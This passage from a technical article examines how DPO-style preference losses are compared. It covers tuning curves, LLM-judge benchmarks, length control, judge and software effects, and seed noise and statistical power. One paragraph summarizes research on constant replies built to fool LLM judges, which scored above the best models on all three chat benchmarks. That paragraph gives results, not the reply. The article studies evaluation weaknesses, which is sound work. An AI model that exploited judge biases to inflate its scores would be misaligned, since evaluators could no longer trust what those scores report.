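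$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i \left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^k - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^k\right]$$

The bracket is the chance that $v_i$ is the highest of $k$ scores drawn from the list with replacement. As an invented example, suppose that five trials of method A score 20, 22, 23, 24 and 25, and five trials of method B score 8, 12, 18, 24 and 30:

| Trials | Expected best, method A | Expected best, method B |
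|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.8 | 18.4 |
| 2 | 23.8 | 22.9 |
| 3 | 24.2 | 25.2 |
| 5 | 24.6 | 27.5 |

B's best score is 5 points higher than A's, but the curve shows that A is the better choice for a team that can do only one or two tuning runs.

The estimate is somewhat low. For five trials of method A it gives 24.6, although the best of the five actual trials was 25. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the formula is biased, and proposed an unbiased replacement. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) then compared three estimators in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better. An unbiased estimate can still vary a lot from one sample of runs to the next.

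The number of runs matters more than the choice of estimator. Lourie and colleagues took two samples of 25 trials each for a pair of text classifiers. In the first sample, one classifier overtook the other after 13 or 20 trials, depending on the estimator, but in the second it never did. They recommend drawing a confidence band around each curve, preferably for the median best score instead of the mean. They call the evidence strong when the two bands don't overlap over a substantial part of the curve, fair when each band excludes the other method's estimate, and weak when only one does.

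Such bands take many runs. In their experiments, bounding the curve up to $k$ trials at 80% confidence took about $6.25k$ runs, so a sweep of 24 runs per method supports claims only up to a budget of about four trials. For an 8-billion-parameter model, 24 runs of each loss is already more than many papers report, and bounding the curve up to 20 trials would take about 125.

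## Choosing an evaluation, and how the choice changes the ranking

Even when each loss is tuned equally, the winner depends on the benchmark. Most papers on DPO variants report scores on one or more of the chat benchmarks AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. In one experiment with nine losses, discussed below, SimPO ranks first on AlpacaEval 2 but scores lower than five of the other eight on MT-Bench.

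### How the three benchmarks produce a score

In all three, the trained model answers a fixed set of prompts and a judge model assesses the answers.

| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 805 general instructions | 500 mostly technical queries | 80 multi-turn questions in eight categories |
| Opponent | GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | GPT-4 (March 2023) | None |
| Usual judge | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo |
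| Judge's output | Probability that the tested model's answer is better | One of five verdicts, in both orders | Grade from 1 to 10 |
| Final score | Win rate, raw or length-controlled | Win rate | Average grade |

On AlpacaEval 2, the judge reads the two answers in a random order. The raw win rate is the average probability it assigns to the tested model's answer being better. If those probabilities were 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 on three prompts, the win rate would be 50%, although the judge favored the tested model on only one of them.

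*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) summarizes Arena-Hard's more elaborate procedure. The judge first writes its own answer, then compares the two answers being judged. Its verdict can range from one being significantly better, through a tie, to the other being significantly better. It judges each question twice, with the order of the answers swapped, because judges tend to favor one position. A Bradley–Terry model turns the 1,000 verdicts into a win rate, and resampling them gives a confidence interval.

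Feuer and colleagues also changed parts of this procedure one at a time, and found that the choice of opponent and the judge's instructions mattered most. Replacing the carefully filtered questions with questions from non-technical Reddit forums hardly changed the ranking, which suggests that the scores depend only modestly on subject knowledge.

In MT-Bench, the judge grades each answer separately, without comparing it to another model's. Meng and colleagues suspect that this grading method and the small number of questions explain why the benchmark separates the losses so poorly.

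### Length control, step by step

Judges favor long answers. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the win rates of 13-billion-parameter models correlated at 0.96 with the number of unique tokens in their answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) shows the effect within a single model. GPT-4 Turbo scores 50% against itself by definition. Prompting it to give as much detail as possible raised its raw win rate to 64.3%, while prompting it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

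Their length-controlled win rate estimates what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. It comes from a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference on each prompt $x$:

$$P(\text{win on } x) = \sigma\big(s + c\,\tanh(\Delta_x / D) + k\,h_x\big)$$

Here $s$ is the tested model's overall strength against the opponent. $\Delta_x$ is the length of its answer minus the length of the opponent's, and $D$ is the standard deviation of those differences. The coefficient $c$ measures how strongly length affects the judge's preference. The tanh function levels off, so an extra 500 characters matter less when the answer is already far longer than the opponent's. In the last term, $h_x$ is the prompt's difficulty and $k$ is how much that difficulty affects this model.

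The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate the difficulty of all 805 prompts from the results of the more than 120 models on the leaderboard, and keep those values fixed.
2. Estimate $s$, $c$ and $k$ for the tested model from its own 805 comparisons. Adding a new model therefore doesn't change anyone else's score.
3. Set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over the prompts.

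As an invented example, suppose that the opponent's answers average 2,000 characters. Two models each have $D$ at 1,000 and $c$ at 0.8, and we take a prompt whose difficulty term is zero:

| | Long-winded model | Brief model |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length, characters | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Strength, $s$ | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Length term | 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.61 | 0.8 × tanh(−0.5) = −0.37 |
| Raw win rate | σ(−0.39) = 40.4% | σ(−0.97) = 27.5% |
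| Length-controlled win rate | σ(−1.0) = 26.9% | σ(−0.6) = 35.4% |

The long-winded model leads by 13 points before the adjustment and trails by 8.5 after it.

The same reversal happened on the real leaderboard in March 2024. Before length control, a Mistral model that Snorkel trained with DPO scored 34.9% with answers averaging 2,616 characters, while Claude 3 Opus scored 29.0% with answers averaging 1,388. Length control lowered the Snorkel model's score to 30.0% and raised Claude's to 40.4%. A Mistral model that Contextual trained with KTO also fell, from 33.2% to 29.7%.

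Dubois and colleagues checked the adjustment against Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Across 38 models, the adjustment raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval 2 and the human votes from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07 for the improvement). Two simpler corrections raised it less. Averaging separately over the prompts with longer and shorter answers gave 0.95, and dividing the win rate by a function of length gave 0.96.

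The correlation of 0.98 was computed across those 38 models, which range from very weak to very strong. It gives little evidence on whether the benchmark can separate two versions of one model that differ by 3 points, which is the usual problem in comparing DPO variants.

The adjusted scores also remain quite sensitive to length. GPT-4 Turbo's score ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%, and an older GPT-4's from 21.6% to 33.8%, depending on whether the model was asked for brief or detailed answers. Some of this may be legitimate, since a detailed answer can be better. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a DPO-trained Llama 3 8B model's length-controlled win rate varied from 23% to 29% depending only on the length limit in the prompt, a difference as large as most of the gaps between variants.

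The regression also can't distinguish short answers that lost because they were short from those that lost because they were bad. Dubois and colleagues showed this by cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but an early version of the adjustment raised it to 25.9% because it attributed the losses to length. They then added a penalty on the length coefficient, which brought the score down to 12.2%.

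### Which variants gain from length control

Length control raises a model's score if its answers are shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's and lowers it if they are longer. GPT-4 Turbo's answers average 2,049 characters. In Meng and colleagues' two Instruct setups, the IPO models' answers averaged 2,024 and 1,983 characters, and each model's raw and length-controlled win rates were identical.

Length control most clearly hurts CPO, which doesn't normalize by length. In the Mistral Instruct setup, CPO's answers averaged 3,245 characters, 50% longer than SimPO's. It beat DPO by 3.9 points on raw win rate but trailed it by 3.0 after length control. It also had the setup's highest Arena-Hard score (22.6, against 21.0 for SimPO). Meng and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard may favor longer answers because it has no length penalty. R-DPO, whose loss includes an explicit term for length, gained the most from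 length control in three of the four setups.

SimPO is a more complicated case. Two later sets of runs help here. *AlphaPO* (2025), which proposes a variant of SimPO, reran both DPO and SimPO on two of the same starting models. The benchmark tracker Wizwand's *Preference Alignment on AlpacaEval weighted gpt4 turbo 2.0* lists another comparison on Llama 3 8B Instruct from January 2026. The table gives answer lengths in characters and SimPO's lead over DPO in points:

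| Starting model | Source | DPO length | SimPO length | Lead, raw | Lead, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Base | Meng and colleagues | 1,477 | 1,868 | 8.3 | 6.4 |
| Mistral Instruct | Meng and colleagues | 1,808 | 2,193 | 9.9 | 5.3 |
| Mistral Instruct | *AlphaPO* | 2,034 | 2,330 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Llama 3 Base | Meng and colleagues | 1,585 | 1,795 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | Meng and colleagues | 1,883 | 1,825 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
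| Llama 3 Instruct | *AlphaPO* | 1,885 | 1,759 | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, pairs ranked by ArmoRM | Meng and colleagues | 2,000 | 1,777 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, pairs ranked by ArmoRM | *AlphaPO* | 1,974 | 1,806 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | Wizwand | 2,041 | 1,836 | 10.2 | 16.0 |

Length control shrinks SimPO's lead over DPO where SimPO's answers are longer and widens it where they are shorter. On Llama 3 Instruct, most of SimPO's advantage comes from this adjustment. In two of those comparisons, the raw win rates differ by at most 0.1 points.

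Meng and colleagues argue that SimPO hardly exploits length, because its length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw win rate. But for Mistral Instruct, the length-controlled rate is lower (32.1% against 34.8%). The comparison is also a weak test, because it depends on whether SimPO's answers are shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's, not DPO's.

A length-normalized loss might lead to shorter answers because it removes one way that DPO can favor longer ones. Suppose that a chosen response has 600 tokens and the rejected one 300, and that training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01. DPO uses total log-probabilities, so the gap between the two responses grows by 6 − 3 = 3 and the loss falls, even though the model has learned nothing about which response is better. With length normalization, both scores rise by 0.01 and the gap doesn't change. Longer responses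 also produce larger gradients in DPO, as both Meng and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues point out, so they can dominate the update.

The evidence for this is mixed. Zhao and colleagues found that adding length normalization to DPO shortened the answers of Llama 3 8B Instruct at every beta. When Meng and colleagues removed length normalization from SimPO, the average answer grew from 1,868 to 2,345 characters in Mistral Base, where the chosen responses tended to be longer than the rejected ones. In Mistral Instruct, where the two had similar lengths, the average fell from 2,193 to 2,067. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that on Llama 3.1 8B, length control raised DPO's score by 3.1 points but SimPO's by only 2.1, and lowered ORPO's by 0.3.

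Length normalization probably counters a length bias in the training pairs, but it doesn't guarantee short answers. Evaluators have to measure, for each dataset and starting model, whether a variant gains from length control.

### Formatting, tone and deliberate cheating

Superficial features other than length can also sway a judge. Dubois and colleagues note that their regression could include others, such as the presence of lists. Arena-Hard's optional style control includes terms for length and for Markdown formatting such as headers, lists and bold text. Meng and colleagues report Arena-Hard scores without this adjustment.

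A regression can only adjust for features that someone has thought to count, and tone is hard to count. Feuer and colleagues tested its effect by altering the answers of a Llama 3 8B model trained with DPO and measuring how much its Arena-Hard score fell:

| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
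| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The judge nearly wiped out the score for sarcasm but took off only 13% for a factual error. That weighting is clearly odd, although the factual edit changed only one statement in each answer, while the sarcastic rewrite changed the whole answer. To save money, the test also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a smaller model than the benchmark's usual one.

Feuer and colleagues also asked judges to rate each answer on five criteria before giving an overall verdict. Across four judges from two companies, the average correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. They conclude that judges weight style most heavily. But a judge's overall impression may instead determine its style rating, so the experiment with altered answers is the better evidence. AlpacaEval's maintainers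 also warn, on the page for their software package, tatsu-lab's *alpaca eval*, that judges may favor style over factuality.

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, found out how far deliberate cheating can go. They built "null models" that give the same uninformative reply to every prompt. Replies that merely praised themselves won less than 1% of the time on AlpacaEval 2. But a reply specially constructed to confuse the judge did better than the best verified models of the time on all three benchmarks:

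| | Constant reply | Best verified model, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| Arena-Hard | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Length control made the cheating more successful because the reply was short. Training on ordinary preference pairs is very unlikely to produce this kind of cheating, so it is no reason to suspect the published scores of DPO variants. But a high score can't by itself show that a model gives useful answers. Researchers are more likely to cause a milder form of the problem by choosing hyperparameters by AlpacaEval score, which selects the model that best fits the judge's preferences.

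Judges also tend to favor the answer in one position. Judging each pair in both orders cancels this bias on average, but a judge that always picked the first answer would then rate any two models as tied. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) studied this problem in recent judges and found that the size of one position effect depended on the version of the software used to access the model. The paper therefore reports each measurement with a software version, a model snapshot and a date.

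### Rankings on tests with checkable answers

The ArmoRM version of Llama 3 Instruct offers a useful comparison of measures, because Meng and colleagues trained it with nine losses and scored all of the models on both chat and math. RRHF and SLiC-HF are two older ranking losses. The MT-Bench grades come from GPT-4 Turbo, and the table is in order of length-controlled win rate:

| Loss | Length, characters | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | GSM8K |
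|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 1,777 | 53.7 | 47.5 | 36.5 | 7.0 | 55.7 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 48.2 | 47.5 | 35.2 | 7.0 | 54.5 |
| R-DPO | 1,933 | 48.0 | 45.8 | 35.1 | 7.0 | 53.0 |
| IPO | 1,830 | 46.8 | 42.4 | 36.6 | 7.2 | 56.3 |
| ORPO | 1,803 | 38.1 | 33.8 | 28.2 | 7.2 | 66.7 |
| RRHF | 1,700 | 37.9 | 31.6 | 28.8 | 7.1 | 58.7 |
| CPO | 2,086 | 34.1 | 36.4 | 30.9 | 7.2 | 67.8 |
| KTO | 1,878 | 34.1 | 32.1 | 27.3 | 7.2 | 66.4 |
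| SLiC-HF | 1,938 | 33.9 | 32.5 | 29.3 | 6.9 | 68.2 |
| None (starting model) | 1,920 | 26.0 | 25.3 | 22.3 | 6.9 | 68.7 |

The four losses that gain most from length control are RRHF (6.3 points), SimPO (6.2), IPO (4.4) and ORPO (4.3). RRHF, SimPO and ORPO all normalize by length, and IPO does too if the code averages log-probabilities instead of summing them.

SimPO, DPO, R-DPO and IPO form the leading group on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, but the same four models are at the bottom on GSM8K. All nine losses reduced the math score, SLiC-HF by only half a point and R-DPO by almost 16. Judging by GSM8K alone instead of AlpacaEval 2 alone would therefore change the recommendation from SimPO to SLiC-HF or no preference training at all.

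Feuer and colleagues found a similar pattern in a different set of Llama 3 8B models. They combined 19 existing benchmarks with checkable answers into scores for instruction following, world knowledge and safety, and compared these with Arena-Hard:

| Loss | Arena-Hard | Instruction following | World knowledge | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 15.7 | 38.6 | 21.3 | 48.5 |
| DPO | 13.8 | 39.4 | 21.4 | 46.8 |
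| R-DPO | 13.6 | 39.6 | 21.7 | 47.4 |
| ORPO | 11.5 | 42.9 | 23.6 | 43.1 |
| KTO | 10.6 | 42.4 | 22.1 | 47.4 |
| None (SFT only) | 4.4 | 41.4 | 23.2 | 47.9 |

IPO ranks first on Arena-Hard and last on both instruction following and knowledge. Apart from ORPO and KTO swapping places, the Arena-Hard ranking of the five losses is the reverse of the other two rankings.

Some of these differences are unreliable. The instruction-following scores have a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so they barely distinguish the losses. The margin for knowledge is about 0.5, so ORPO's 2.3-point lead over IPO is probably real. The safety column is doubtful because elsewhere the paper reports a safety score of 48.5 for the same DPO model, equal to IPO's. It also reports two different Arena-Hard scores for the SFT model, 9.2 in one table and 4.4 in another.

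Both reversals may have occurred because the losses changed their models by different amounts. Training harder on chat preferences tends to improve chat scores and weaken other abilities. SimPO showed this trade-off when Meng and colleagues raised its learning rate. If so, part of the ranking reflects how much training changed each model, and researchers who choose settings by chat score will systematically select runs that changed the model more. The trade-off isn't inevitable, however. On Gemma 2 9B, SimPO raised the length-controlled win rate by 21 points and left GSM8K at 88.0, slightly above its starting value of 87.4.

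Feuer and colleagues also compared rankings of eight leading models across benchmarks. Arena-Hard correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena's human votes, but only at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two suites with checkable answers. LiveBench and HELM correlated at 0.94 with each other. With only eight models, the standard 95% interval around a correlation of 0.51 runs from about −0.3 to 0.9. The results are consistent with the view that judges measure something closer to popularity than to correctness, but don't establish it.

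### Judge version, decoding and software

On MT-Bench, changing the judge affects scores far more than changing the loss. In the Mistral Base setting, Meng and colleagues' DPO model scores 7.3 with GPT-4 as the judge and 5.9 with GPT-4 Turbo, while their SimPO model scores 7.3 and 6.0. Comparing one paper's GPT-4 scores with another's GPT-4 Turbo scores would therefore show a gap of more than a point even if the models were identical.

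The other benchmarks have the same problem. *Triple Preference Optimization* (2024) evaluated models released by the SimPO project on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge, and attributed the large differences from the published scores to the change of judge. When Dubois and colleagues tried three judges on AlpacaEval, an older GPT-4 scored 30.2% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 20.5% with Claude 3 Opus and 34.3% with Mistral Large. All three judges ranked the five tested models in the same order, but most of those models were much further apart in score than two DPO variants usually are.

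Decoding settings, which control how the model generates its answers, also differ between papers. In the SimPO paper, Meng and colleagues sampled answers for AlpacaEval 2 at a temperature of 0.7 for Mistral Base, 0.5 for Mistral Instruct and 0.9 for both Llama 3 setups. For Arena-Hard, they always took the most probable token. *Icon²* (2025) used a temperature of 0.7 for Llama 3 Base, a penalty on repeated text, and a later version of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Its scores therefore aren't comparable with those in the SimPO paper, even where the starting model and the benchmark have the same names.

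Scores for a model that nobody has retrained can isolate these effects. *SimPO* and *RainbowPO* both evaluate the same downloaded Llama 3 8B Instruct model, but the length-controlled win rates they report for it differ by 3 points, which must come from the evaluation.

The evaluation software can change scores even when the settings stay the same. SourcePulse's *SimPO by princeton-nlp*, a summary of the project's code repository, lists version 0.6.2 of the alpaca-eval package as a requirement for reproducing the AlpacaEval 2 results, because later versions changed the evaluation. According to EvalScope's documentation, *alpaca eval*, its version of the benchmark doesn't support length-controlled win rates, so its scores are raw win rates.

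The chat template, which marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, is another common source of error. A popular program for running models sometimes inserts the start-of-text marker twice when used with an updated version of the Llama 3 tokenizer. Meng and colleagues list mismatched templates among the possible reasons for their models' poor math scores. Evaluators can catch both problems by printing the exact prompt that reaches the model.

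Tests with checkable answers need the same care. *Evalverse* (2024), an evaluation library, found that the program running the model, the number format and the number of worked examples in the prompt could all easily change benchmark scores. For example, on GSM8K with five worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 68.7 before SimPO training and 55.7 after it, a loss of 13 points. With a different setup and no examples, the same two models scored 78.5 and 57.4, a loss of 21 points. Strict and lenient answer matching can also produce different GSM8K scores.

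### What to report

All three chat benchmarks are still in use. *Icon²* reported all of them in September 2025, the comparison listed by Wizwand used AlpacaEval 2 in January 2026, and Gorbatovski and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard in 2026. The opponents are now old but can still separate research models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, so AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are reasonable choices for comparing models of that size. MT-Bench adds little, because most differences between losses on it are a few tenths of a point or less.

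A comparison should report the raw win rate, length-controlled win rate and average answer length side by side for the starting model and each loss. If a variant leads only after length control, the accurate claim is that it gives shorter answers that the judge model rates as equally good. This can be useful, but it doesn't show that the answers are better.

At least two judges, preferably from different companies, should score the same saved answers. This costs little compared with training. Feuer and colleagues spent $600 on their experiment with four judges. If the judges disagree about which loss is better, the difference is too small or too subjective to support a general claim. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all four judges in that experiment showed the same strong link between style and overall score.

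For this reason, a comparison also needs at least one measure with checkable answers, such as math or instruction following, run with the same settings for every model. Researchers should choose it before the sweep and report it for the same trained models that produced the chat scores. Otherwise, they could take the chat score from a run with a high learning rate and the math score from a run with a lower one, even though no single model achieved both.

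A paper should report the exact judge version, temperature, template and package version, and publish the answers that were judged. If a company withdraws the judge model, other researchers can then rescore the answers with a new one.

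## Separating a real gain from noise

A benchmark score depends partly on which prompts the benchmark happens to include and which random seed the researchers used in training. A gain is evidence about the loss only if it is large compared with the noise from both sources. Published error bars usually cover only the noise from the choice of prompts.

### Prompt noise and paired comparison

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool. The standard error is roughly the typical distance between the measured score and the score on the whole pool. For a model that gets a share $p$ of $n$ questions right, it is

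$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A 50% win rate on AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts has a standard error of 1.8 points, and a score of 50% on GSM8K's 1,319 questions has one of 1.4. The 95% confidence intervals are about two standard errors either way, or ±3.5 points for AlpacaEval 2 and ±2.7 for GSM8K. This calculation treats each prompt as a win or a loss. AlpacaEval 2 uses the judge's probabilities, which vary less, so its real standard errors are a little smaller. For DPO on Llama 3 Instruct, Meng and colleagues report a standard error of 1.4 points, while the calculation gives 1.7.

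If two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 1.4 times that of either one. But two models tested on the same prompts tend to find the same ones hard, and a paired comparison takes advantage of this. As an invented example, suppose that two models answer GSM8K as follows:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 530 | 150 |
| A wrong | 110 | 529 |

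Model A scores 51.6% and model B 48.5%, a lead of 3.0 points. If we treat the scores as independent, the difference has a standard error of 1.9 points and a p-value of 0.12. (The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good.) A paired comparison excludes the 1,059 questions on which the models agree, leaving 150 that only A answers correctly and 110 that only B does. The standard error is then about $\sqrt{150+110}/1319$, or 1.2 points, and the p-value is 0.013, below the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

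When scores aren't simply right or wrong, the paired standard error depends on how strongly the two models' scores correlate from prompt to prompt:

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B\,\text{Corr}(A,B)}$$

If two models' scores each have a standard error of 1.4 points and their per-prompt scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing the scores by prompt lowers the standard error of the difference from 2.0 to 1.4 points. This only requires saving each model's score for each prompt.

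Sampling several answers per prompt also reduces the error, because part of it comes from randomness in the model's answers. Miller calculates that if the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. Lowering the temperature is not a substitute, because it changes the model's behavior and can make scores vary more from question to question.

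### Training noise

A paired comparison can show that one trained model beats another, but it can't by itself show that one loss beats another, because retraining with a new seed would have produced a different pair of models. *AlphaPO* is unusually explicit that its error figures are the standard deviation of the win rate "over different instructions", which leaves out training noise. The error figures from Meng and colleagues are about the same size and appear to be of the same kind.

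Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, describe what can happen when researchers don't measure variation between training seeds. They were using SFT to teach models to reason in Greek, and for several weeks they blamed disappointing accuracy scores on the training data and built five more datasets. Then they retrained one configuration with three seeds and got 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The range of 7.7 points was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had been trying to interpret. Their 1,000-question test implied an error bar of only ±3.4 points.

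Training noise varies a great deal between setups. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, plain DPO and a proposed variant both had small spreads over three seeds. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) retrained SimPO on Mistral 7B Instruct three times, and *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, includes two KTO runs and two SimPO runs. The table gives standard deviations across seeds:

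| Source | Method and measure | Seeds | Spread, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* | DPO, two benchmarks | 3 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| *Learning Where It Matters* | SimPO, AlpacaEval 2 raw win rate | 3 | 1.4 |
| *CaveBench* | KTO, overall score | 2 | 1.8 |
| Li | DPO, GSM8K | 5 | 2.3 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | SFT, Greek reasoning | 3 | 4.4 |

Two runs are too few to estimate the spread between runs; in *CaveBench*, both SimPO runs scored 57.2. Even with three seeds, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the estimate to six times it. Some setups also fail on certain seeds. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained Gemma 2B with online DPO and found that scores on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9, because some runs collapsed.

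For SimPO on Mistral Instruct, prompt noise and training noise are each about 1.4 points. If DPO has the same spread, the difference between one SimPO run and one DPO run has a standard error of about 2.4 points, even with paired prompts. SimPO's original lead of 2.6 points over DPO in raw win rate on Llama 3 Instruct would then be about one standard error.

### Seeds, power and many comparisons

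Researchers usually compare two methods over several seeds with Welch's t-test. It divides the difference between the two averages by its standard error, $\sqrt{(s_A^2 + s_B^2)/S}$, where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations across seeds and $S$ is the number of seeds per method. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) describes a reinforcement learning example in which two groups of five seeds differed significantly (p = 0.031), even though both groups ran the same algorithm with the same code.

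At a threshold of 0.05, a test of two equally good methods wrongly finds a difference about one time in 20. If 19 variants were all exactly as good as DPO and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such false alarm would be 62%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 0.0026 here. The software library *evalci* (2026) offers two less strict alternatives. Holm's method limits the chance of any false alarm, as Bonferroni does, but relaxes the threshold after each significant result. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the results called significant.

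The opposite mistake is to miss a real gain. Statistical power is the chance of detecting a difference of a given size when it exists. To detect a true difference $\Delta$ when the spread across seeds is $\sigma$, each method needs roughly

$$S \approx 2\left(\frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

seeds, where $z_\alpha + z_\beta$ is 2.8 for 80% power at a threshold of 0.05. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of seeds. For 90% power, Kirouane and Petrocheilos would have needed about 11 seeds per configuration for their largest effect and about 40 for one of 3.2 points, which they couldn't afford.

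Low power also makes significant results misleading. With five seeds per method and a spread of 2.27 points, a difference must reach 3.3 points to be significant at the 0.05 level. If the true gain is 1 point, every significant result therefore overstates it more than threefold or has the wrong sign. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that underpowered experiments were widespread in language-processing research and warned of this exaggeration.

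### One hundred runs on GSM8K

Li applied seeds and a correction for multiple comparisons to DPO and 19 variants. The study uses OXRL, a framework in which 51 training algorithms share the same code apart from the loss. Every run started from Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct and used preference pairs that the model had generated from GSM8K's training problems. With five seeds for each of 20 losses, this part of the study took 100 runs and only about 30 GPU-hours. The table gives GSM8K accuracy in percent, with the spread across seeds and the uncorrected p-value against DPO:

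| Loss | Average | Spread | Difference from DPO | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.62 | 1.80 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.60 | 1.45 | +2.84 | 0.052 |
| IPO | 52.36 | 0.75 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.16 | 1.58 | +2.40 | 0.093 |
| CPO | 51.43 | 1.57 | +1.67 | 0.22 |
| GPO | 50.98 | 2.41 | +1.21 | 0.44 |
| Robust DPO | 50.89 | 2.13 | +1.12 | 0.44 |
| cDPO | 50.72 | 1.89 | +0.96 | 0.49 |
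| KTO | 50.48 | 2.11 | +0.71 | 0.62 |
| Hinge | 49.87 | 2.43 | +0.11 | 0.94 |
| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | | |
| ODPO | 48.37 | 3.20 | −1.39 | 0.45 |
| APO | 48.07 | 2.73 | −1.70 | 0.32 |
| EXO | 47.52 | 2.92 | −2.24 | 0.21 |
| FocalPO | 47.04 | 3.27 | −2.73 | 0.17 |
| R-DPO | 46.79 | 2.47 | −2.97 | 0.084 |
| Beta-DPO | 45.75 | 4.31 | −4.02 | 0.11 |
| AlphaPO | 41.68 | 5.13 | −8.08 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | −11.54 | <0.0001 |

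After the Bonferroni correction, no variant is significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO is significantly worse. Li concludes that practitioners can safely use plain DPO and that the differences between it and the variants ranked above it in the table are noise.

The paper says that five seeds give 80% power to detect effects of at least 1 point, which it equates with 0.8 standard deviations. This is wrong on both counts. With DPO's spread of 2.27, 1 point is only 0.44 standard deviations, and five seeds would detect an effect of 0.8 standard deviations only about 20% of the time. If both methods have DPO's spread, the power is:

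| True gain over DPO, points | Power at p < 0.05 | Power at p < 0.0026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | Below 1% |
| 2 | 23% | 3% |
| 4.1 | 71% | 19% |
| 4.6 | 80% | 26% |
| 7.8 | Over 99% | 80% |

The study could reliably detect only gains of about 8 points or more, and would almost always have missed a gain of 1 or 2 points. Detecting a 1-point gain with 80% power would take about 81 seeds per loss, even without the correction.

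### ORPO's lead and SimPO's deficit

ORPO's 4.1-point lead over DPO is significant at the ordinary threshold but not after correction for multiple comparisons. Its 95% interval runs from 1.3 to 6.9 points. The Bonferroni correction widens the interval to about −2 to +10, so the data are compatible with a slight loss or a very large gain. Holm's method leads to the same conclusion, as does the Benjamini–Hochberg method at a 5% false discovery rate. At a 10% rate, Benjamini–Hochberg would count four differences as real, with ORPO and DPOP better than DPO, and AlphaPO and SimPO worse. The finding that no variant beats DPO therefore depends on a reasonable but strict choice of correction.

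The test also covers only training noise, since all runs answered the same 1,319 questions. Prompt noise would widen the intervals further.

If ORPO's lead is real, its preference term may contribute little to it. In a separate comparison with three seeds, SFT alone scored 54.4 on this model, higher than any of the offline preference losses tested. ORPO's loss is mostly SFT, and its score of 53.9 is close to 54.4.

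SimPO's 11.5-point deficit is statistically the clearest result in the table, but it reflects the settings. Li reports using each variant's published defaults without tuning, yet SimPO ran with beta at 0.1, which is far below its published range and low enough to make the target margin unreachable. The deficit is therefore evidence only against this configuration. AlphaPO, which generalizes SimPO and comes second to last, may have had the same problem, but the paper doesn't list its settings.

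No variant reached significance, even though the top one had an effect of more than two standard deviations. Li argues from this that tuning is unlikely to change the conclusion that no variant won. But an effect that large should be easy to confirm, so the result mainly shows that five seeds were too few for the corrected threshold.

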